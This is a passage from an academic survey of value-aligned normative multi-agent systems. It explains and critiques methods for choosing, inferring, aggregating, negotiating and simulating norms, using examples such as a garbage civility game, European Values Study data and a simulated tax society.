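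The regulator might try to break the tie by recording that Obl(cg) also promotes timeliness, since it lets agents walk past garbage that isn't in their way. The 2020 definitions do not allow this, for two reasons:

- Exclusive norms may not promote the same value, and Obl(cg) is exclusive with Per(kg), which promotes timeliness.
- A general norm must promote every value that its specific norms promote, so Obl(ca) would have to promote timeliness too.

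If we ignored these conditions and counted Obl(cg) as promoting both values and each other norm as promoting only one, Obl(cg) would be chosen whichever value ranked first. The regulator's preference would then make no difference.

Labels can separate the two obligations, but which one ranks higher depends on where one label ends and the next begins. The numerical method scores Obl(cg) at 0.4 on civility and Obl(ca) at 0.5. If the regulator labels Obl(cg) "promotion" and Obl(ca) "high promotion", Obl(ca) is chosen on civility alone, however late it makes the agents. If both are labelled "promotion", they tie on civility and the choice depends on timeliness. Obl(cg) is then chosen because its label for timeliness is "demotion", while Obl(ca) has "high demotion".

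The table compares the methods. When one value ranks above the other, the added scores use weights of 2 and 1. In the last column, Per(kg) highly demotes civility and highly promotes timeliness.

| Ranking | Added scores | Yes-or-no promotion | Graded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civility first | Obl(cg) | Obl(cg) or Obl(ca) | Obl(ca), or Obl(cg) if both have the same civility label |
| Equal | Per(kg) or no norm | Any of the three | No norm |
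| Timeliness first | Per(kg) | Per(kg) | Per(kg) |

### Protecting a value or trading it

Rank order suits a regulator who won't trade the top value for anything else. With graded labels and a single value at the top, the method never selects a norm that harms that value, because such a norm ranks below the neutral one. Adding scores doesn't guarantee this. Neither does the yes-or-no method, as the denial of admission to the elderly shows.

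The drawback of rank order is that the smallest recorded gain in the top value outweighs any loss in lower ones. When the two cleaning norms have different civility labels, rank order selects the wide obligation. Adding weighted scores would select it only if civility weighed more than five times as much as timeliness. A regulator may prefer civility without wanting to give it that much priority. Similarly, among values of equal rank, one "high demotion" label outweighs any number of ordinary promotions.

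Choosing by rank order can also leave the top value with fewer norms that promote it, because the rank of the best norms counts before the number of norms. Suppose civility ranks above quiet, and the regulator can adopt either one norm that promotes both or three norms that promote only civility. The single norm ranks above each of the three, so anti-lex-cel places it above all three together, and the regulator gets one norm for civility instead of three.

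Adding scores allows compromises such as Obl(cg), but it requires numbers that are hard to justify. Labels are easier to supply, though the regulator still has to decide whether two norms deserve the same label. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia and colleagues recommend rank order, yet in 2023 they published both the method with graded labels and a new method that adds scores. In their 2021 paper, they say that whether rewarding excellence is suitable depends strongly on the context.

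A regulator that adds scores could also use labels to first rule out any norm that harms a value it will not trade off against others. If that value were civility, the regulator would rule out the permission to kick and use the weights only to choose between the two cleaning obligations and no norm at all.

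## Finding out which values a society prefers

A regulator needs to know which values its society prefers, whether it adds up scores or compares norms by rank. Serramia and colleagues (2023) assume that the regulator has this information, but acknowledge that obtaining it is still an open problem. They also try one possible source, an opinion survey.

### A value system from survey answers

The European Values Study has surveyed people in up to 47 European countries and regions every nine years since 1981. Serramia and colleagues used its 2017 data on Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic to choose norms about adoption by homosexual couples and about divorce when it is justified. Each action has two incompatible candidate norms, one permitting it and one prohibiting it. The values are religion and permissiveness, which the researchers relate to sexual freedom.

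Serramia and colleagues assumed that respondents who consider religion important in their lives would rank it above permissiveness, and that all other respondents would rank permissiveness higher. Religion's weight is the share of respondents in the first group, and permissiveness's weight is the share in the second. In Sweden, 371 respondents considered religion important and 818 did not.

The judgements of the two actions come from two other questions. One asked respondents how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. The other asked, on a ten-point scale, whether divorce can be justified. Serramia and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from -1 to 1, then used the religious group's average as the judgement for religion and the other group's average as the judgement for permissiveness. Skipping an action counts as the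 exact opposite of performing it, so a permission's promotion score equals the judgement, and a prohibition has the same score with the opposite sign.

| | Sweden | Albania | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of religion | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Weight of permissiveness | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Adoption, judged by religion | 0.44 | -0.64 | -0.09 |
| Adoption, judged by permissiveness | 0.61 | -0.58 | 0.12 |
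| **Score for permitting adoption** | 0.56 | -0.62 | 0.07 |
| Divorce, judged by religion | 0.56 | -0.33 | 0.01 |
| Divorce, judged by permissiveness | 0.76 | -0.18 | 0.32 |
| **Score for permitting divorce** | 0.70 | -0.29 | 0.25 |

For adoption in Sweden, the calculation is 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56. The weights are 0.31 and 0.69, which add up to 1. The paper's worked example puts each weight first, but its general formula puts the weight second, so a reader could mistake 0.44 and 0.61 for the weights.

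The method recommends permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania.

### When the ranking makes no difference

Sweden and Albania get opposite norms because people in the two countries understand the values differently. Their rankings also differ, with Swedes mostly putting permissiveness first and Albanians mostly putting religion first, but this doesn't decide the outcome. In Sweden both values count in favour of both actions, and in Albania both count against them, so no set of positive weights could change either result. With Albania's weights, permitting adoption in Sweden would still score 0.49, and with Sweden's weights, permitting it in Albania would still score -0.60. Serramia and colleagues point out that religion in Sweden is more favourable to the two actions than permissiveness is in Albania.

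The ranking matters only for adoption in the Czech Republic, where the two values conflict. The method would recommend prohibiting adoption there if religion had more than 57% of the weight, but religion's actual weight is 22%.

The values also have less influence in the survey example than they seem to. The weights are the sizes of the two groups and the judgements are the groups' average answers, so the weighted sum is roughly the average answer of all respondents. A regulator could therefore get the same recommendations by averaging everyone's answers about parenting and divorce, without asking about religion. To learn something from the values themselves, the regulator would need to ask respondents separately how well each action fits each value.

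The questions also differ from the norms. Someone may doubt that homosexual couples are equally good parents and still oppose a ban on adoption. Someone else may think divorce is rarely justified but want it to be legal when it is, which matches the candidate norm. The method would count both as supporters of prohibition. Serramia and colleagues present the example only as an illustration, and say the general method would still apply if some of its assumptions needed to change.

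### The steps of value inference

A more systematic approach is value inference, a process that Liscio and colleagues proposed in 2023. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe its three steps:

1. Value identification finds the values that matter to people in a particular context.
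2. Value system estimation works out how much each person cares about each of these values.
3. Value system aggregation combines the individual value systems into one for the whole society.

In the survey example, Serramia and colleagues chose the two values themselves, estimated each person's preference from a single answer, and counted how many people held each preference.

An omission in the first step is hard to correct later. Suppose the regulator of the public civility game asks residents only about civility and timeliness, although many of them worry most about being hit by flying garbage. Even if the estimates are accurate and the aggregation is fair, safety will have no weight of its own. To find such values, researchers talk with the people affected, run experiments or use programs that classify texts, according to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and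 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026).

The second step can use what people say or what they do. Surveys are simple, but few people can say how many times more they care about one value than another. Programs can instead estimate the weights from people's choices.

### Learning values from choices

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 388 train travellers in Switzerland, each of whom chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the time between one train and the next). The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway.

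In their model, a function A gives each route a score, which is the weighted sum of how well the route serves each value. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to analyse comparisons between pairs, turns the scores of two routes e and e′ into the strength of the preference for e:

p(e, e′) = exp A(e) / (exp A(e) + exp A(e′))

The result is 0.5 if the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the score of e rises above that of e′. The program adjusts the weights until the predicted preferences match the travellers' choices as closely as possible. To find groups with different values, it alternates between assigning each traveller to the value system that best predicts their choices and adjusting each value system to fit the travellers assigned to it.

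With one value system for everybody, the model matched 80.7% of choices on average and put almost all the weight on comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest this may be because the program could define comfort in whatever way best fitted the choices. Their definition did not determine which route was more comfortable in the 28% of comparisons where one route had fewer changes and the other a shorter headway.

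With three groups, the match rose to 84.5%:

- About 262 travellers cared mainly about comfort, which had 92% of the weight.
- About 88 put 70% of the weight on time and 26% on comfort. Business trips were more than twice as common in this group as in the whole sample.
- About 38 put 89% of the weight on cost. Shopping trips were almost twice as common as in the whole sample, and incomes were 9% lower.

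The program formed the groups without data on income or the purpose of the trip, so these patterns suggest that the groups reflect real differences. A single value system can hide such differences. About a third of the travellers belonged to the two groups that cared most about time or cost, yet the single system gave those values almost no weight.

The data did not clearly show how many groups there are. The researchers scored each grouping on both its accuracy and how distinct its groups were, and two groups scored best. They preferred three because two raised the share of choices matched only to 81.5%. A model without explicit values matched about 96% of the choices, but what it learned did not fit the researchers' definitions of time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The researchers conclude that a simple weighting of easily understood values cannot fully explain the choices. A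 regulator that uses such weights can interpret them, but they describe people less accurately.

### Learning values from behaviour

In their 2026 study of individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried to recover value systems from longer sequences of actions. They used simulated agents, whose true weights they knew. The program first learned what each value means from pairs of action sequences, each pair labelled with how much better one sequence served the value than the other. It then estimated each agent's weights with inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers the goals that would explain an agent's behaviour.

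In the first simulation, firefighters had to balance professionalism, which means following good firefighting practice, against proximity, which means saving lives above all else. The program recovered the weights to within about 0.002. In the second, drivers chose routes through part of Shanghai's road network, guided by sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program reproduced the drivers' behaviour perfectly, but some of its estimated weights were wrong. For example, one type of driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the program estimated them as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45.

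The errors arose because fast roads also tended to save fuel. Many routes therefore served both efficiency and sustainability. Different weights on the two values explained the same behaviour, so more data of the same kind would not solve the problem.

Such errors matter to a regulator when a new norm has different effects on values that used to rise and fall together. Suppose a proposed speed limit scores 0.5 on sustainability and -0.1 on efficiency, and does not affect comfort. Its overall score would be -0.07 with the driver's true weights, so the regulator should reject it, but the regulator would enact it because the estimated weights give 0.03. To detect the error beforehand, the regulator would have to offer drivers choices in which the faster route uses more fuel.

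Estimating the weights was also easier in the simulations than in real life. The program had access to the agents' complete decision rules, not just a sample of their behaviour. The agents also acted only on their values, whereas a real driver may take a slow road out of habit or to visit a friend.

The other 2026 paper, by Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, extends the approach to whole societies. Their program shows agents pairs of action sequences, and the agents indicate which one they prefer overall and which one better serves each value. The program continues to collect these comparisons as it learns, using sequences produced by the behaviour it has learned so far.

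The tests used 15 simulated firefighters with five different value systems and 28 simulated drivers with 14. On comparisons the program had not seen, the learned value systems matched 96.8% of the firefighters' preferences and 90.8% of the drivers'. An earlier version that learned only from a fixed set of answers matched 91.5% and 77.1%. The new program sorted the firefighters into four or five groups and the drivers into four to six. It was less successful at learning what the drivers meant by comfort, matching only 74.8% of their answers. Two groups with different preferences sometimes ended up with the same behaviour.

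All three studies assume that members of a society largely agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much weight they give it. In the train study, the researchers defined the values from timetables and prices, which guaranteed agreement on their meaning. The European survey suggests that this assumption can fail badly across countries, since the meaning of the values decided the results in Sweden and Albania. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold in multicultural societies either.

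Behaviour also depends on the norms already in force. If the regulator fines agents for leaving garbage in their way, they may clean it up without caring about civility. If it permits kicking, a resident may kick garbage aside because everyone else does, yet vote for a rule that makes everyone clean. A program that learns values from this resident's behaviour would rank timeliness above civility. But the regulator needs to know which rule the resident would want for everyone, which their behaviour under the present rule may not reveal.

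### Combining different value systems

Even if the regulator accurately estimates every resident's values, it usually has to set one norm for a street they all share. If it follows the majority's ranking of values, the majority may impose its values on everyone else. Finding groups with different values reveals this problem but does not solve it.

Aggregation methods can give the minority more influence. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention a method by Lera-Leri and colleagues that can aim for anything from maximum utility to maximum fairness. It uses ℓp-regression, which for a single weight means choosing the number x that minimises

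Σ |x − x_i|^p

where x_i is the weight that person i gives to the value. If p = 1, the result is the median, which minimises total disagreement. If p = 2, it is the average. As p grows, the result approaches the midpoint between the two most extreme people, which makes the largest disagreement as small as possible.

Suppose that seven residents give civility 90% of the weight and timeliness 10%, while three give civility 20% and timeliness 80%. The choice of p then decides which of the garbage norms the regulator enacts:

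| Method | Weight of civility | Norm chosen by adding scores |
|---|---|---|
| Median (p = 1) | 0.90 | Obl(ca): clean up everything in sight |
| Average (p = 2) | 0.69 | Obl(cg): clean up what is in the way |
| Midpoint (very large p) | 0.55 | No norm |

Using the average instead of the median lowers the majority's score only slightly and spares the minority more than half of the harm. By the majority's weights, the narrow obligation, which the average selects, scores 0.31, and the wide one, which the median selects, scores 0.35. By the minority's weights, the narrow obligation scores -0.32 and the wide one -0.70.

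The midpoint gives the minority even more protection, but it depends entirely on the two most extreme views. If a single member of the minority claimed to give civility no weight, the midpoint would fall to 0.45 and the regulator would permit kicking, so people would have a reason to exaggerate. The three residents cannot move the median by taking a more extreme position, but the median also ignores how far their views are from the majority's.

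Choosing p is a value judgement about how much protection a minority deserves. If we assume that each respondent gives all the weight to one value, the weights in the survey example are averages. Using the median or the midpoint instead would not have changed the recommendation in any of the three countries.

Albania's recommended norms would most restrict couples who want to adopt or divorce, but the survey calculation doesn't treat these couples as a separate group. Religious and non-religious respondents both disapproved on average, so averaging within each group hid any dissenting views before the method combined the groups. Changing the weights for religion and permissiveness cannot recover those views.

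The calculation also treats permissions and prohibitions as exact opposites. But if the law permits divorce, people who disapprove of it can stay married, while a prohibition also binds people who approve of divorce. A regulator concerned about minorities could require a prohibition to have a clearly positive score, or remove prohibitions that violate basic rights from the list of candidates.

### Negotiating the norms

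The regulator could also let people with different values negotiate the norms. *Nova* (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework in which software agents do this, each on behalf of one party. The parties need to agree only on a set of norms, not on a ranking of values.

In Nova, a norm specifies who is bound or authorised, to whom they are accountable, when the norm applies, and what action it covers. It can be a commitment, a prohibition or an authorisation. An authorisation is stronger than the permissions in the civility game, because whoever grants it must make sure the other party can use it.

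Each offer in a negotiation is a complete set of norms. The party that receives it can accept it, make a counteroffer or end the negotiation. To make a counteroffer, an agent revises the norms it has received in one or more of these ways:

- It changes who the norm applies to, for example from a whole government agency to one officer.
- It changes the condition or the action, for example by requiring the patient's consent.
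- It changes the type of norm, for example from an authorisation to a prohibition.

Each party's agent gives the values weights that add up to 1. A revision gains the full weight of every value it serves better than before and loses the full weight of every value it serves worse, regardless of the size of the change. The agent considers only revisions with a positive total. For example, letting only one officer access medical records is better for privacy and worse for national security, so a hospital that cares more about privacy would propose it. An offer's score is the sum of the scores of the steps that lead to it, so it depends partly on how many steps the agent divides a change into.

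The agent links these revisions into a graph of possible offers, where offers further from the start are usually better for its own side. It begins with an offer far along the graph and concedes as the deadline approaches. Among equally good offers, it picks the one most similar to the other side's latest offer. It accepts any offer that scores at least as high as the one it was about to make.

In an example from Aydoğan and colleagues, a government agency asks for unrestricted access to patient records, and the hospital responds with a complete prohibition. The agency then proposes access only in national security cases. The hospital agrees but limits access to a single officer. A regulator choosing between the two first offers could not have selected this norm, because neither contained it. Residents negotiating about garbage could likewise arrive at the narrow cleaning obligation even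 if nobody had listed it as a candidate.

### The experiment with human negotiators

To test Nova, Aydoğan and colleagues asked 16 computer science students to negotiate for the government agency against a program representing the hospital. In the challenging setting, seven students had to obtain access without restrictions. In the concession setting, the other nine could settle for access by one officer in national security cases. The researchers compared Nova with a simpler program that conceded one step at a time regardless of the deadline and chose at random among offers at the same stage.

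| Average result | Challenging: Nova | Challenging: simpler program | Concession: Nova | Concession: simpler program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint benefit (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rounds of negotiation | 8.7 | 11.0 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Rating of the agreement (0 to 10) | 6.4 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Collaboration (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Transparency (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

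The joint benefit is the average of the two sides' scores for the agreement. Nova did better on every measure, but only the three ratings in the concession setting differed significantly. The differences in joint benefit were large but not quite significant, with p-values of 0.08 and 0.09. In each setting, three students reached no agreement with the simpler program, which lowered its averages.

With so few participants, one person could affect the results considerably. In the challenging setting, one student gave Nova a rating of 1 and the simpler program a 10 after reaching similar agreements with both. The students were also told what to value, and people may concede less readily when their own privacy or security is at stake.

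### Who takes part and what happens if talks fail

Negotiation protects a minority more directly than aggregation does, because every party must accept the agreement. The three residents who care most about timeliness could refuse the wide cleaning obligation no matter how many others wanted it. They could also trade, for example by accepting a duty to clean on the way home in return for permission to kick in the morning.

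This protection covers only the parties that take part. In the hospital experiment, the hospital and the government agency negotiated over patients' records, but the patients took no part. The hospital put privacy first, but patients might have insisted on giving consent or on being told when an officer had seen their records. A survey or a study of people's choices can include thousands of people, far too many to all negotiate with each other.

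The right to refuse also favours whoever is content with the existing situation. If no norm applies to garbage and the talks fail, hurried residents can keep kicking it aside. They can therefore demand large concessions before they agree to anything, even if they are a small minority. The regulator could weaken their position by announcing in advance which norm will apply if the talks fail, but it would again need to decide which values matter most to choose that norm.

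## Judging norms by simulating the society they govern

The judgement functions of Serramia and colleagues score a norm by the action it regulates. A regulator could instead simulate the society with the norm in force and score the norm by the outcome. For example, an obligation to clean up garbage would score well on civility only if the simulated street ended up clean.

### Values as preferences over states

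*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) defines a value as a preference over states of the world. For a given agent and value v, the function Prf_v(s, s′) gives a number from -1 to 1 for how much better or worse state s′ is than state s. For example, an agent that values equality between men and women prefers a state in which they earn the same to one in which women earn less.

Actions lead from one state to another, and a norm can change where they lead. Without taxes, receiving a salary of 1,000 makes an agent 1,000 richer. Under a norm that taxes income at 20%, the same action makes it 800 richer. To find out how well a norm n is aligned with a value, Sierra and colleagues follow the world under that norm along many possible sequences of states, called paths, and average the change in preference at each step:

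The alignment of a norm n with a value v is the average preference, according to v, for each new state s′ over the state s before it, taken over every step in x paths of l steps each: Algn(n, v) = Σ Prf_v(s, s′) / (x · l).

The result lies between -1 and 1. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible path, which is impractical in all but the smallest worlds, so the researchers sample paths at random. They also treat every transition as equally likely, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

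The test case for the definition is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each player gains 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the cooperator gains nothing. The possible norms are no tax, a flat tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes 5 from a gain of 9, 3 from a gain of 6, and nothing from a gain of 3. One measure of inequality is the gap between the players' totals divided by the larger total.

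Suppose that over ten games one player always defects, while the other cooperates five times and defects five times. Without taxes they end up with 60 and 15, an inequality of 0.75. The flat tax leaves them with 40 and 10, so inequality stays at 0.75. The incremental tax leaves them with 35 and 15, which lowers it to 0.57. In the simulations of Sierra and colleagues, the incremental tax also aligned best with this kind of equality whenever one player always took the same action and the other chose at random.

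The result depends on how an agent defines equality. Sierra and colleagues also tried two weaker definitions, which combine equality with the agent's own gain. The three norms tied under both definitions unless the other player always defected.

The simulation also leaves out a side effect of the incremental tax. Under this tax, two players who both cooperate keep 3 each, the same as if they had both defected, so they no longer gain anything by cooperating. Real players might defect more often in response, but the simulated players choose at random whatever the tax.

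### What a simulation adds and what it requires

Sierra and colleagues object that the 2018 method for selecting norms takes as given how far each norm supports a value. The 2023 judgement functions partly answer this objection, but they still evaluate the action and not its results. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) call that approach deontological, meaning that it evaluates conduct in itself, and describe their own as consequentialist.

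The difference is largest when agents disobey. Suppose ten pieces of garbage lie in the street and the regulator measures civility as 1 minus twice the share still there in the evening. If all agents obey the obligation to clean up everything they see, civility is 1. If they pick up only three pieces, civility is -0.4. The judgement functions give the norm 0.5 in both cases.

A simulation also measures the combined effect of all the norms in force, including interactions that adding up separate scores would miss. But the regulator needs a model of the world, a model of how agents behave, and a formula to represent each value. If the behavior model wrongly assumes that agents will obey, the obligation to clean gets a perfect score even though the real street stays dirty.

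Averaging changes in preference has a drawback of its own, which a driving example shows. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, apply the definition to a car that can be in a safe state, an unsafe state or an accident. A norm of always driving slowly keeps the car safe, so nothing changes and the norm's alignment with safety is 0. A norm of driving fast when safe scores about -0.22. The ranking is right, but the slow-driving norm gets the same score as a norm about the colour of the car. (The example also gives slow driving only a 90% chance of keeping the car safe, which the calculation leaves out.)

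When a preference is the difference between the scores of two states, the changes along a path add up to the last state's score minus the first's, so the states in between don't affect the total. Montes and Sierra use a simpler measure, the expected score of the final state. A norm that keeps a good society good can therefore score highly, but hardship along the way doesn't affect its score.

### A society that pays taxes

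Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, use simulation to design norms as well as to compare them. Their parametric norms contain adjustable numbers, such as the amount of the fine in a parking rule. The regulator chooses the kinds of norms, and a program searches for the best numbers.

Their example is a society of 200 agents, each with a random initial wealth between 0 and 100. The model ranks them by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40, from the poorest (group 1) to the richest (group 5). Ten of the agents always try to evade taxes. In each round, agents pay taxes into a common fund, the fund grows by 5%, and the agents get all of it back. Four norms govern this:

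- Collection sets a tax rate for each wealth group.
- Redistribution sets the share of the fund that each group receives, which its members divide equally. The five shares add up to 100%.
- Detection sets the probability of catching an evader in a given round, up to a limit of 50%.
- Fines set how much a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

Together these norms have 12 parameters. The regulator's two values are equality and fairness, and each has a formula that scores the final state:

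- Equality = 1 − 2 · GI, where GI is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. It is 0 if everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 if one agent has everything.
- Fairness = 2 · P − 1, where P is the share of evaders who end up in the poorest group.

A norm system's alignment with a value is the society's average score on that value over 500 simulated histories of ten rounds each. Without taxes or fines, nothing changes, and the society scores 0.34 on equality. It scores -0.59 on fairness because about one evader in five happens to start in the poorest group.

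Montes and Sierra search for good parameters with a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on evolution. It starts with 100 random norm systems. To make a new system, it twice draws two systems at random and keeps the better-aligned one, then blends the parameters of the two winners. The five best systems pass unchanged into the next generation. The method suits this problem because it needs only each candidate's score, not a formula for how the score depends on the parameters. But it takes a lot of computation, since each generation requires half a million simulated rounds.

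The search stops when a system scores above 0.9, so the "optimal" norms that Montes and Sierra report are the best the program found before stopping, and better ones may exist.

| | Norms for equality | Norms for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, groups 1 to 5 | 20%, 29%, 26%, 35%, 27% | 1%, 30%, 37%, 72%, 66% |
| Shares of the fund, groups 1 to 5 | 20%, 22%, 19%, 26%, 13% | 2%, 23%, 42%, 24%, 9% |
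| Probability of detection | 44% | 45% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% |
| Alignment with the chosen value | 0.95 | 0.93 |

An alignment of 0.95 with equality corresponds to a Gini index of only 0.025. The norms achieve this by taxing all groups at similar rates and paying them back similar amounts. If every agent paid 27% of its wealth and received an equal share of the fund, each agent's distance from the average wealth would shrink by 27% per round. About 4% of the original distance would remain after ten rounds.

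An alignment of 0.93 with fairness means that 96.5% of evaders end up in the poorest group. This happens without tougher enforcement, since detection and fines are about the same as in the system for equality. According to Montes and Sierra, evaders who escape detection rise into the richer groups, which pay heavy taxes that go to the middle. Evaders who are caught fall into the poorest group, which pays almost no tax but receives almost nothing, so they cannot recover.

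### When the formula leaves out what matters

The fairness norms also trap agents who have always paid their taxes. The poorest group has 40 members and there are only 10 evaders, so at least 30 members are law-abiding. They receive the same tiny share of the fund as the evaders in the group. Montes and Sierra report that most law-abiding agents end up in the lower half of the original wealth range.

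The fund pays out more than it takes in, so the society as a whole does not become poorer. But the norms make some honest agents poorer and others richer, for reasons unrelated to evasion. Most people would call this unfair, but the formula counts only where the evaders end up, so the harm to honest agents did not lower the norms' score in the search.

The equality formula has a similar gap. Under the equality norms, most evaders become the richest agents in the society. Ten agents out of 200 have little effect on the Gini index, so the system still scores 0.95.

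A regulator can try to repair the formula after seeing such results, for example by subtracting points for every law-abiding agent who loses wealth. But it has to look at the simulated society to discover the problem, because the alignment of 0.93 doesn't reveal it. The regulator would have the same problem in the public civility game if it measured civility by the garbage left in the street and agents hid their garbage behind a hedge. Judging actions would avoid this mistake, since hiding garbage is a different action from carrying it to a bin.

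### How much each norm contributes

The search scores whole norm systems, so it does not show which norms are responsible for the result. To find out, Montes and Sierra borrow the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. For a norm n in a system N, it is

φ(n) = Σ [ |M|! · (|N| − |M| − 1)! / |N|! ] · [ Algn(M ∪ {n}) − Algn(M) ],

summed over every set M of the other norms. This is the same as adding the four norms one by one in each of the 24 possible orders, noting how much the alignment changes when n joins, and taking the average. The average is necessary because the norms depend on each other. A fine has no effect if the probability of detection is zero, so its contribution depends on whether detection is already in place.

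A simulation needs a tax rate to run, so "removing" a norm means setting its parameters to a baseline. Montes and Sierra set tax rates to 0%, give all groups equal shares of the fund, and use no detection or fines.

| Norm | Contribution to equality | Contribution to fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Detection | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Fines | 0.01 | 0.41 |

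Each column refers to the system designed for that value. Apart from rounding, the contributions add up to the improvement over the unregulated society, which is 0.61 for equality and 1.52 for fairness. Fairness depends almost equally on redistribution, detection and fines, while equality seems to depend almost entirely on collecting taxes.

Montes and Sierra conclude that inequality falls as soon as agents pay their taxes, before any money is returned to them. The published tax rates do not support this. If we use each group's average initial wealth and ignore evasion, the first round of taxes lowers the Gini index only from 0.32 to 0.31. Paying the fund back to agents then lowers it to 0.21. Taxing everyone at similar rates leaves their relative wealth almost unchanged, while the roughly equal payments help the poor catch up.

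Redistribution gets so little credit because the baseline also divides the fund equally. "Removing" this norm replaces nearly equal shares with exactly equal ones. Montes and Sierra say that a good baseline leaves the society unchanged, but many baselines meet this condition. With no taxes or fines, the fund is empty, so the rule for dividing it has no effect. A baseline that gave the whole fund to the richest group would also leave the society unchanged, and redistribution would then get much more credit for equality.

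A norm with a Shapley value of zero may still be useful. The 2022 paper describes a system designed for both values together, in which tax collection has a Shapley value of 0.00 and the other three norms have 0.27, 0.25 and 0.31. (These add up to 0.83 but should total 0.88, so at least one may be wrong.) Montes and Sierra found that adding a norm to this system sometimes lowers its alignment, so tax collection may raise alignment when combined with some norms and lower it when combined with others. A regulator who wants to repeal a norm should simulate the society without it rather than rely on the norm's average contribution.

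### Whether two values are compatible

Norms designed for one value may help or harm another. Montes and Sierra call a set of values compatible to degree d under a norm system if the system's alignment with each of them is at least d. The highest possible d is therefore the system's lowest alignment with any of the values.

The equality norms score -0.28 on fairness, and the fairness norms score 0.60 on equality. These scores are also the degrees to which the two values are compatible under each set of norms. Montes and Sierra conclude that pursuing equality harms fairness, while pursuing fairness promotes equality to some extent.

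This comparison leaves out the society's starting scores. Without regulation, it scores -0.59 on fairness and 0.34 on equality. The equality norms raise fairness by 0.31, and the fairness norms raise equality by a similar amount, 0.26, to 0.60. The final scores differ so much mainly because the society starts out moderately equal by one formula and very unfair by the other.

The 2022 paper adds two ways to design norms for both values at once. One multiplies the equality score by the fairness score and searches for the highest result, with an adjustment so that two negative scores cannot produce a positive one. The other searches for the norms that make the two values as compatible as possible, by maximising the lower of the two scores.

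| Norm system | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for equality | 0.95 | -0.28 |
| Designed for compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Designed for the product | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Designed for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| No regulation | 0.34 | -0.59 |

Both compromises are much better balanced than the systems designed for a single value. The product system has a higher fine than either single-value system, at 77%, but it catches evaders less often, with a detection probability of 31%. It also taxes every group except the poorest at more than half of its wealth. Its combined score is 0.66. The compatibility system has the highest fine, at 85%, but is less fair by the formula than the product system. Its equality score of 0.74 does not reflect the society's split into two classes, one with more than 50 units of wealth and one with less. All the evaders are in the lower class.

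Multiplying scores can also give perverse results. If fairness is negative and equality is positive, raising equality makes the product more negative. The equality norms score higher than no regulation on both fairness and equality, but their product is -0.26, compared with -0.22 for no regulation. A regulator who compared only these two options by the product would therefore leave the society unregulated. Maximising the lower of the two scores avoids this, because improving both scores always raises the lower one.

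### Searching for several values at once

Each of these compromises requires the regulator to decide, before the search begins, how to combine the values. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, postpone that decision. Their program, NOVA (unrelated to the negotiation framework of the same name), treats each value as a separate objective and searches for norm systems that offer the best available trade-offs.

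It compares systems by Pareto dominance. One norm system dominates another if it is at least as good for every value and better for at least one. The Pareto-optimal set contains every system that no other system dominates. Someone who cares only about the listed values has no reason to choose a system outside this set.

In Montes and Sierra's results, all four designed systems dominate having no regulation because they score higher on both equality and fairness. But none of the four dominates another, because any system that scores higher than another on equality scores lower on fairness. A regulator can therefore use dominance to rule out having no regulation, but not to choose among the four systems.

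To choose among these, the regulator has to decide how much each value matters. If it adds up weighted scores, the best system depends on the ratio of equality's weight to fairness's. The system designed for fairness is best below a ratio of about 0.45, the product system from there to about 4.7, the compatibility system between about 4.7 and 4.9, and the system designed for equality above that. A regulator that weighted the two values equally, or gave either one double weight, would choose the product system, though only narrowly if fairness counted double.

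A regulator can also choose without weights. One that wanted to protect whichever value did worse would prefer the compatibility system, even though it almost never has the highest weighted total. Having the whole set lets the regulator see what it would gain and lose with each choice before committing to it. For instance, moving from the product system to the compatibility system raises equality by 0.03 and lowers fairness by 0.14.

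### Values that belong to different groups

Riad and colleagues use the same tax society but give its members different values. The government wants equality. The richest group wants as large a share of total wealth as possible, the second richest wants to gain as much as possible from the fund, the middle group wants fairness, and the poorest group wants a low tax rate. The second poorest group has no value of its own, so the researchers can see how others' values affect it.

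With five values, it is harder for one norm system to dominate another, because a system that is slightly better for even one value is not dominated. The choice of search algorithm also matters. Riad and colleagues compared four evolutionary algorithms over 30 runs each. MOMBI2 was by far the worst with two values, but with five it was one of the two best, as measured by how much of the range of possible outcomes its solutions dominate. A regulator who relied on a single algorithm could therefore miss good compromises without knowing it.

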